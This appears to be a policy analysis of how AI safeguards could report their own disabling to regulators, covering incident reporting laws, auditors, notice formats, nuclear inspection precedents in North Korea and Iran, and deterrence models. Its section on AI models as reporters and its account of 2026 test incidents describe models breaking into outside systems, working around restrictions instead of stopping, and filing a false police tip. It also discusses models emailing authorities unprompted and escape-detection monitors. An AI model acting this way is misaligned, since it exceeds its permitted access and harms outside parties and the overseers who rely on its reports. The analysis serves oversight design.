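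The European Union has two sets of rules. Article 73 of its AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it will matter little until the Act's rules for those systems take effect. The Code of Practice covers the largest general-purpose models. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that those that decline, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

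| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Is disabling a safeguard reportable without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | Only if the model does it by deception and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
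| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as California |
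| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of a provider's main duties | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of the weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not in itself, though a security breach can be |

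The source for the Illinois penalties is a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. In all three states the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report but cannot be fined for failing to.

None of the five requires a company to report that it has deliberately switched off its own safeguard. Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only when a model tricks its developer's monitoring system in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so a developer does not have to report that an engineer turned the system off to save money. In the EU, Article 73 applies only when an incident or malfunction has led to harm. The Code might cover an intruder disabling a filter, because that could be a serious cybersecurity breach,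 but it probably doesn't cover a company's decision to disable its own.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. An earlier New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act listed "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a reportable safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that this wording was still in the bill the legislature passed in 2025. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), replaced it with California's definition. Even the old wording had a gap, since a company could argue that a control it had switched off on purpose had not "failed".

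#### Incidents without a duty to report

Events in July 2026 show how much these definitions leave out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, and was running them without the safeguards that come with released products.

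SB 53, as written, probably did not require Anthropic to report these incidents. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, and the models were not deceiving Anthropic. Anthropic published the incidents anyway and says it notified everyone affected. But it found them only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, the incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

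The deadlines in the table that start when a company discovers an incident don't limit how long discovery can take. A company that takes two months to notice an incident and reports it to California 14 days later has met the 15-day deadline. These deadlines also give the company less reason to look hard for incidents, since finding one starts the clock. With a self-reporting safeguard, the clock starts when the control fails. Under the three-miss rule, the regulator would learn within about three hours that the hosted filter had stopped reporting.

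Employees can also report that a safeguard has been disabled. California protects staff who manage these risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their employer has broken SB 53, and Kodama and Chen note that general state law protects the company's other Californian employees too. Large developers must also let risk staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. Employees could reveal a disabled filter that no sensor had caught, but only if someone is willing to risk their career. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

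### Changes to a published safety framework

The state laws can indirectly make the removal of a safeguard public. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and comply with it. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California already requires this, New York will from January 2027, and Illinois will from January 2028.

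Suppose the company's framework promises a filter that screens every request for help with biological weapons. If the company switches off the filter without changing the framework, it has broken the law and risks a fine of up to $1 million in California, but it has no duty to report the violation. If it changes the framework first, it has to tell the public, although possibly not until a month after the filter went off.

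Frameworks can also be too general for this to matter. The laws require a description of how the developer "approaches" its mitigations (New York requires detail on how it "handles" them), so a company might write only that it uses "appropriate safeguards". It could then exempt its largest customer from screening without changing the framework. A separate rule requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer sets the criteria for what is substantial in its own framework, and a filter outside the weights may not count as part of the model.

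A legislature or regulator could close much of this gap by requiring the framework to list each safeguard by name with its minimum performance. The entry for the hosted filter would be the sample definition with its 95% floor. If the company then removed or weakened the filter, it would have to either change the published text openly or break the law.

The European Code sets a shorter deadline and covers more situations. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update to their framework within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must also review the framework after near misses and when their mitigations become less effective. A filter whose effectiveness had dropped from 97% to 90% could therefore prompt a review even if nobody had been harmed, though the signatory still judges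 whether the decline is big enough.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor could receive notices, or check that the company is sending them. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be hired.

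An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good reason to ask who picks these auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year change to this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

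Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making them up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. This was true even of auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it. The factories under the new system also reduced their pollution.

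The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, but its market is much smaller. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those depend on the developers for access.

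Illinois has dealt with part of this problem. SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must have an audit every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which was much of the problem in Gujarat. New York dropped the audit requirement from its final law.

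A regulator could copy the Gujarat system by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a common fund and having someone else repeat a sample of their checks. New York's law already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the new office, and a similar charge could finance the fund. For the hosted filter, a second auditor could rerun the secret test on a few randomly chosen days and compare the scores.

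### AI models as reporters

AI models might also do the reporting themselves. An agent working inside a company can read the company's code, messages and settings, and might notice that someone had turned off a monitor. Some models already tend to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had suitable tools and was told to take initiative, it often acted boldly, in some cases by emailing the media and law enforcement. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions because a model could act wrongly on incomplete or misleading information.

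In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. It took two months for anyone to detect and report the submission, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed the incident among other unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

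The false tip shows two problems with letting models write to authorities, although it was not an attempt to report a disabled safeguard. The recipient cannot tell whether the message is true or whether a model sent it. The police were right to treat this tip as spam, but they might well have done the same with a genuine warning sent through the same web form.

Models are also easy to mislead about their own situation. The models in the July cybersecurity tests attacked real companies after Anthropic mistakenly told them they had no internet access. An operator who wanted to hide a disabled filter could deliberately mislead the model by giving it a false log or telling it that the exercise was a test. The operator can also change the model's instructions, retrain it not to report, or replace it with another model.

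A safer arrangement is to use a model as a sensor and leave the reporting to simple, fixed software. Anthropic has built something like the sensor. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The system would be a self-reporting safeguard if it also sent a signed notice to a regulator, along with check-ins to show that the classifier was running. The model would never decide whom to contact or what to write, and the company could not persuade it to withhold a report.

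### What a notice should contain

Under the state laws, a report has to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description, though the official forms also cover whether the company was using the model internally. The European Code requires much more, including the root cause, the chain of events and what the company has done about it. Under the Code, the company must also provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

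A self-reporting safeguard can deliver both the speed and the detail if the notice comes in two parts. The device and the recipient's server fill in the facts they can establish immediately, and the operator adds an explanation later. A notice about the hosted filter might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice number | 212 | Device |
| Safeguard | Registered filter 0417 | Device |
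| Event | Paragraph (a): requests reaching the model without passing through the registered filter | Recipient's server |
| Last valid check-in | 3 March, 14:00 | Recipient's server |
| First failed check-in | 3 March, 15:00 | Recipient's server |
| Evidence | Expected fingerprint 7c1e a94b, received e03f 51d2 | Device and recipient's server |
| Extent | 40 of 120 servers | Device |
| Announced maintenance | None | Recipient's server |
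| Service still running | Yes | Device |
| Cause | Engineer loaded an unregistered update | Operator, within 24 hours |
| Repair | Registered version restored at 17:20 | Operator, within 24 hours |
| Contact | Duty engineer, with telephone number | Operator, in advance |

The two check-in times set an upper limit on how long the filter could have been off before anyone knew. In the example, the engineer could have loaded the update at any point in the hour before 15:00. The number of affected servers helps the recipient decide how urgently to act, since an unregistered filter on one test server is much less worrying than one on every server. The recipient should verify this number, because an operator that has tampered with the software might also have altered it.

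Numbering the notices consecutively makes a missing one obvious. The recipient should also return a signed receipt, so that the operator can later prove the recipient got the notice.

The tachograph rules are a useful precedent for lawful interruptions. If a repair requires breaking a tachograph's seal, the vehicle must carry a written statement of the date, time and reason, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days. An inspector who removes a seal must record its number and the number of any replacement. A notice about a repaired chip should similarly identify the old part and the new one. Otherwise an operator could report a chip as replaced and keep using it somewhere else.

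### Trade secrets, privacy and misuse by the recipient

AI companies will object that notices expose trade secrets. The sample notice contains no code, weights or filter rules, and nobody can work out a program from its fingerprint. But it reveals how many servers the company runs and when it has outages, which a competitor would like to know. The state laws already protect more sensitive material than this. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They also let companies remove trade secrets from published documents if the companies describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

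Privacy is easy to protect when the safeguard is a filter, because the notice doesn't need to include anyone's requests. It is harder with monitors on internal agents, because a flagged action might contain an employee's messages or a customer's medical records, and a regulator can't judge the alert without seeing some of it. The notice could give only the category and time of the action, and the operator would have to preserve the full record in case the regulator asked for it. The tachograph rules are a good model for deletion, although their three-hour limit would be too short for an AI incident. Deleting the data a few weeks after the recipient has ruled out tampering would be more realistic.

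The recipient could misuse the notices. An official might leak one to a competitor, or a government might use a harmless lapse as an excuse to punish a company it disliked. A foreign government that received notices about American chips could learn where the largest clusters were and when they were out of action. The recipient's server would also be a target for hackers, because it would hold a live list of services whose filters were off.

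The tachograph rules' bans on other uses and on automatic penalties would help here, but AI reporting laws are looser. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and it may consider the risks to trade secrets and security but doesn't have to. California's officials must "strongly consider" those risks before sharing. A stricter law could name the permitted uses, require the recipient to log each time someone opens a notice, and let the operator inspect that log. If the recipient is a foreign government, the notice could contain only the safeguard's number and the type of event, and an auditor acceptable to both sides could hold the rest.

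But with too much secrecy, the public couldn't tell whether the regulator was ignoring its notices. The states plan to publish only anonymous, combined figures each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that even these figures may be vague to avoid identifying anyone. Publishing each notice 90 days after the operator restores the control would be more informative, and by then an attacker could do little with it.

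## Responding to a notice

The recipient of a notice has to find out what happened, stop the operator from destroying evidence and decide on the consequences. If nobody has agreed in advance how to do this, the operator can carry on while officials argue.

### The recipient's procedure

The table sets out six steps, with illustrative time limits for the hosted filter and the exported chips.

| Step | Staff | Legal power | Filter | Chips |
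|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the notice and open a case | A duty officer at all hours | None | 10 minutes | 1 day |
| Check through a second channel | A technical analyst | Access to power and network companies' records; permission to hold test accounts | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Preserve evidence | An analyst to copy records | A duty on the operator to keep everything from the moment of the notice | At once | At once |
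| Inspect | Two inspectors | A right to enter at short notice | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| Apply the response fixed in advance | An official who can sign the order | A licence condition or a statute | Within a day of each finding | Within a day of each finding |
| Restore the control with a new baseline | Inspectors and testers | Power to restrict the service or chips until they pass | 3 days | 1 month |

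Staffing one duty desk around the clock takes five or six people. At the lapse rates assumed earlier for 100,000 chips, about 150 cases a year would remain after the second check. If each occupied two inspectors for a week, including travel, the recipient would need about seven inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) put the cost of monitoring Iran under its 2015 nuclear deal at €9.8 million a year. Contributions from outside the regular budget paid for €4.3 million of this, and the pledges ran out the following August. If the recipient's funding were as short-term, it would struggle to keep experienced inspectors.

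The second channel must not depend on the operator. For the filter, the recipient can send test requests from its own customer accounts. For chips, the power company can say whether the data centre is still drawing electricity. The power check is only a rough one. Ansari points out that AI training can't be distinguished by power use alone from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

The duty to preserve evidence should begin automatically with the notice and cover logs, settings, the loaded program and any parts the operator removes, because evidence can disappear before an inspector arrives. In May 1994, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that made it impossible for inspectors to find out whether it was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed. An AI operator could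 similarly destroy evidence by wiping a server.

To inspect, the recipient of a notice needs a legal right of entry and a plan for when the operator refuses. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. The IAEA could only declare the country non-compliant and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. The recipient of a notice from an AI safeguard could make consent to inspection a condition of the export licence or of registering the service, and treat a refusal as proof that the safeguard has been disabled.

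The agreed response might look like this:

| What the recipient has established | Hosted filter | Exported chips |
|---|---|---|
| The lapse has no explanation yet | Check-ins every ten minutes; explanation due within 24 hours | Every chip at the site must pass a new check |
| The explanation is missing, or the second channel contradicts it | The company takes the service offline | The exporter pauses deliveries to the customer |
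| The operator disabled the control or refused inspection | A fine and a year of outside supervision | The government revokes the licence; the exporter ends sales and support |

The measures in the first two rows can follow automatically because they are easy to reverse. The fine has to wait for a finding because about two-thirds of the chip cases that reach an inspector would still be innocent. Waiting is also in line with the tachograph rule against automatic penalties.

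### North Korea, December 2002

North Korea had frozen its reactor and related plants at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to monitor them with seals and cameras. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), which the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, sent to its board on 30 December. The later dates come from the fact sheet.

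| Date | Event | Days after the first report of cut seals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and threatens to act alone | −9 |
| 21 December | Inspectors report that North Korea has cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the cameras | 0 |
| 22–24 December | North Korea does the same at the used-fuel pond, the fuel plant and the plant that extracts plutonium | 1–3 |
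| 27 December | North Korea tells the inspectors to leave | 6 |
| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA's board calls for full cooperation | 16 |
| 12 February | The board refers the matter to the Security Council | 53 |
| 9 April | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 109 |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea reports a nuclear test | 1,388 |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions | 1,393 |

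The IAEA had nine days' notice of North Korea's threat, and its inspectors were on site when North Korea carried it out. The pond held more than 8,000 used fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium. ElBaradei wrote to North Korea immediately, and the agency sent a list of the equipment that had to stay, which North Korea ignored. The IAEA recounted that the last inspectors took home all the cut metal seals to preserve what evidence they could.

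Nobody had agreed on what would happen next. The IAEA could write letters, report to its board and ask for access, but it could not itself impose a penalty that mattered to North Korea. The board and then the Security Council each needed time to agree on a text. Meanwhile, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged it to accept inspections, effective 11 January. It had told inspectors in December that it would restart the reactor within one to two months, and that period had passed by the time the Council issued its statement.

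There was also little left to withhold from North Korea. In November, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, the international body supplying the country with fuel oil had decided to suspend deliveries. North Korea gave the suspension as its reason for ending the freeze. An AI exporter that had already stopped selling to a customer would likewise have little left to withhold if that customer then disabled the safeguards on its existing chips.

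After talks among six countries, inspectors returned in July 2007, confirmed that the plants had shut down, and applied new seals. In September 2008 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras from the plutonium plant, and in April 2009 the inspectors left again.

### Iran, 2022 to 2026

The IAEA lost its monitoring in Iran more gradually. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal, but it let the agency's cameras keep recording as long as the recordings stayed in Iran. On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove the cameras. The agency's board had just censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices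 and stored them in Iran under seal. Routine inspections of the enrichment plants continued.

A more serious breakdown in inspections began in June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the board adopted another resolution on Iran's stockpile.

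According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. The agency could no longer say how much there was or where it was. It had a second channel, commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic around tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. In February 2026 the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February.

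On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The IAEA's statute requires this step after a finding of non-compliance, but the board waited almost 15 months to take it. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany defended the delay as giving Iran more chances to comply. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, opposed the referral.

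Iran denies any non-compliance. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's argument that Iran closed the sites because of the attacks. Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", but the four Western governments cite the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle remains. Iran's president has offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

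By mid-November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started, and still did not know exactly where it was.

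### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors can't measure every container of uranium every day, so they measure each one once, seal it and point a camera at it. As long as the seal and the camera record remain intact, inspectors can rely on the old measurement. This unbroken record is called continuity of knowledge. If the record breaks, a new seal shows only that nobody has opened the container since that seal went on.

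Inspectors can repair some of the damage from a monitoring gap by measuring again. In 2002 the IAEA told its board that restoring continuity at Yongbyon would take new seals and cameras, and new measurements of the nuclear material. Production during a gap is harder to reconstruct. Suppose a workshop makes 800 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while its cameras are off. If it hides 300 and declares 500, inspectors who return will count 500, which matches the declaration.

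In June 2022 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had three or four weeks before it lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's nuclear programme, after which the programme's state would be "anybody's guess", as The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reports. That November, after five months without cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops, the agency reported that even if Iran resumed full cooperation, a new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would remain uncertain. Inspectors would have to check the stored recordings against Iran's declarations and records, and would still have no recordings for the months without equipment. They could not rule out that activity in those months had been very different from before.

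#### What an AI system did during a gap

For the hosted filter, the recipient needs to find out what the model produced for users while the filter was off. If the company kept the requests and answers, the recipient can run the registered filter over them and count how many it would have blocked. This would show how serious the gap was, but users would still have any dangerous instructions they had received. If the company kept no logs, or could have edited them, the recipient has to assume that dangerous requests got through.

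Someone might also have copied the model's weights during the gap. The company could restore the filter and pass every later test while the copy ran elsewhere without the filter. As with the hidden centrifuges, counting what the operator declares can't prove that nothing else exists.

An internal agent is harder to account for, because the effects of its actions can outlast the gap in monitoring. It might have changed code, created accounts or started other agents while its monitor was off. Restarting the monitor would not reveal any of this, so setting a new baseline has to include a review of everything the agent was able to alter.

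After a chip goes silent, its location and condition are easy to check again, but the work it did in the meantime isn't, because that work leaves the chip looking exactly as it did before. Suppose all 100,000 exported chips went silent and each averaged 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, which is the threshold for a frontier model in the American state laws. A three-day outage at one site with 20,000 chips would allow only 2% of that number of operations. This is too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but far more than anyone needs to strip the safeguards from an existing one.

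Ansari describes a method, still at the research stage, that could help with this. Chips would regularly save fingerprints of the model they were training, and inspectors could later rerun parts of the training to see whether the results matched. A chip whose logging was off during the gap would have no fingerprints to check. The method could still be useful if operators had to produce fingerprints for every large model, because they would have trouble explaining a model that had none.

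A new baseline should include a written statement of what remains unknown. For the filter, the recipient would confirm the registered program, repeat the secret test and review the surviving logs. For chips, it would check each one, replace any signing keys that someone might have copied, and assume the chips ran at full power during the missing hours. Any later certificate should cover only the period after the new baseline, because a claim of continuous monitoring across the gap would be false.

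### Whether the warnings worked

On one view, the warnings in these cases were valuable even though nobody acted on them effectively. In the North Korean case, governments knew within a day which seals were gone and which plutonium was at risk. North Korea did not deny cutting the seals and argued only that it was entitled to. By contrast, the IAEA had no evidence of its own about the alleged uranium programme, because none of its monitors covered it and its requests for clarification went unanswered. The early warning also gave other countries nearly four years to negotiate, apply pressure or prepare before North Korea's first nuclear test.

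But a warning only prevents an operator from plausibly denying that it disabled the safeguard. In both countries, the IAEA concluded that it could not rule out that nuclear material had gone missing, not that any had. An AI company caught with its filter off could likewise admit the lapse but insist that no harm had resulted.

The opposing view is that without an agreed response to an alarm, violators learn that they can disable safeguards with few consequences. ElBaradei said at the time that North Korea had set a "dangerous precedent" (IAEA, 2002). More than three months of meetings produced an expression of concern, and sanctions came only after a nuclear test. Iran asked for the cameras to be removed so soon after the board censured it that the request looked like retaliation, which suggests that monitoring had become a bargaining tool. The US ambassador to the IAEA defended the 2026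 referral as "necessary to send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional".

The record doesn't fully support this either. Iran has suffered heavily since 2022, although much of the harm had other causes. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that no veto could block. This response was fixed in advance, but it did not restore inspectors' access. The bombing was far harsher, and it ended most of the monitoring that remained. Two cases also can't show how often the system deters countries, because those that leave their seals alone attract no attention.

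A fixed response probably needs to include a way to lift the penalty as well as the penalty itself. Otherwise, an operator that has already received the full penalty has no reason to let inspectors in. For example, the rules for the exported chips could require deliveries to resume 30 days after every chip at the site passes inspection. That would also limit how long an exporter could punish a customer for an innocent lapse.

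How useful a warning is without a response depends on how long the operator needs to do harm. North Korea took years to build a bomb after it cut the seals. A diverted cluster might need weeks to train a large model, which leaves some time to intervene, but a model without a filter could give someone dangerous instructions within minutes. Disabling a filter therefore needs to trigger a response within hours, such as taking the service offline. A regulator can more easily impose this on a domestic company than the IAEA could on North Korea, because a company can't withdraw from the law of the country where it operates. A foreign government that holds diverted chips would be much more like the nuclear cases.

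### The nuclear standard for AI hardware

Ansari argues for tamper evidence, modeled on the IAEA's, by considering who might attack the hardware. Companies trying to avoid licensing costs would mostly attack the software. Well-funded groups outside government could use commercial equipment to extract a key by measuring a chip's power use, or disrupt its checks with sudden voltage changes. Governments have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for them. Ansari therefore wants protection that is more expensive for companies and private groups to break than to comply with, and that leaves evidence if a government attacks it.

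This is a sensible target for detecting large training runs, which need thousands of chips. Absolute security is probably unachievable, and waiting for it would leave the hardware with no safeguard. But the standard is weaker against a backdoor that a government inserts during manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Such a backdoor could affect an entire production run without anyone opening a chip after it left the factory.

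The nuclear comparison also overstates what tamper evidence can do. The IAEA combines seals with material accounts, inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, and most of these depend on the country's consent. In Iran nearly all of them stopped within weeks. Ansari acknowledges the need for consent and notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, don't give off radiation that border detectors can pick up, and that people can copy a model's weights. Another difference is that inspectors who regain access to uranium after a gap can weigh it again, but a finished computation may leave nothing to measure.

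Before a regulator could rely on the standard, it would therefore have to set a maximum gap, short enough that the chips could not complete a forbidden training run before someone responds. The standard would also have to specify the response, because in both nuclear cases the recipient knew it had lost its monitoring and still couldn't get it back.

Ansari estimates that the most important on-chip mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Physical inspection and rough power monitoring are possible now, so an early version of nuclear-style assurance for AI would rely mainly on them.

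## Estimating deterrence and evasion

Even a response that everyone agreed on in advance prevents disabling only if operators expect it to cost them more than they would gain. The basic model has the same form as Takáts's rule for banks. An operator disables the control when:

gain > chance of a notice × chance of a response × penalty

Suppose the company with the hosted filter would earn an extra $2 million by switching it off. The penalty is $10 million, and the recipient has a 90% chance of getting a notice. If the recipient penalises only 10% of the cases it hears about, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $0.9 million, and the company switches the filter off. If the recipient penalises 30% of them, the expected penalty is $2.7 million, and the company leaves the filter on. The company breaks even when the recipient penalises just over 22% of them.

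A better sensor would hardly change this. With a 10% chance of a response, a perfect sensor would raise the expected cost only from $0.9 million to $1 million. If notices go to an understaffed office, the money for a better sensor would probably do more good if spent on investigators.

The formula assumes that the recipient never penalises an honest operator. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of a $10 million fine even with the filter on, it would expect to lose $1 million either way. Switching the filter off would then add only $1.7 million to its expected costs at the 30% response rate, so the company would do it.

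### Fines under New York's law

New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) caps RAISE Act penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the $10 million in the example. The table shows the company's expected cost at different penalties, still assuming a 90% chance of a notice.

| Chance of a response | $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty | $10 million penalty |
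|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.09 million | $0.27 million | $0.9 million |
| 30% | $0.27 million | $0.81 million | $2.7 million |
| 100% | $0.9 million | $2.7 million | $9 million |

New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which could not deter it from a $2 million gain even if the fine were certain. To deter the same gain with the $3 million limit for a repeat violation, the state would have to penalise about three-quarters of the cases it heard about. The limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. For any developer large enough to be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

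The state could collect more by counting several violations. Failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework are separate grounds for a fine, but the section does not specify whether a month without a filter is one violation or thirty.

A fast response can partly make up for a small fine. If the $2 million is a year's profit from running without the filter, a recipient that restores the filter within a week of every notice limits the gain to about $38,000 in those cases. The expected gain falls to about $235,000, so a $1 million fine imposed after 30% of notices would be enough to deter, with an expected cost of $270,000. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the one case in ten in which no notice goes out, so a better sensor becomes worth paying for.

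### Inspection games

The formula treats the chance of a response as fixed, but the recipient chooses where to send its inspectors, and operators try to predict that choice. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) starts from the simplest version, in which one inspector chooses whether to visit and one operator chooses whether to comply.

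If the inspector always visits, the operator complies and the visits waste money. If the inspector then stops visiting, the operator violates. Because neither side can settle on one action, the game typically has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random with particular probabilities. With a $2 million gain from violating and a $10 million penalty, the operator is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of a visit is 20%. If a visit costs the inspector $50,000 and prevents $5 million of harm whenever there is a violation, the inspector is indifferent between visiting and not visiting when the operator violates 1% of the time.

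Doubling the penalty in this game does not reduce violations. The inspector makes half as many visits, which is enough to keep the operator indifferent between complying and violating, and the operator still violates 1% of the time.

The inspector can avoid this by committing to a visit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits the mathematician Michael Maschler with introducing this idea, called inspector leadership, and shows that an operator facing a committed inspector acts legally as long as inspections remain. In the example, a binding promise to visit 21% of the time would make compliance the better choice. But the inspector must then keep paying for visits that find nothing, which is hard to defend when budgets are tight. A statute that fixes a minimum number of inspections would help.

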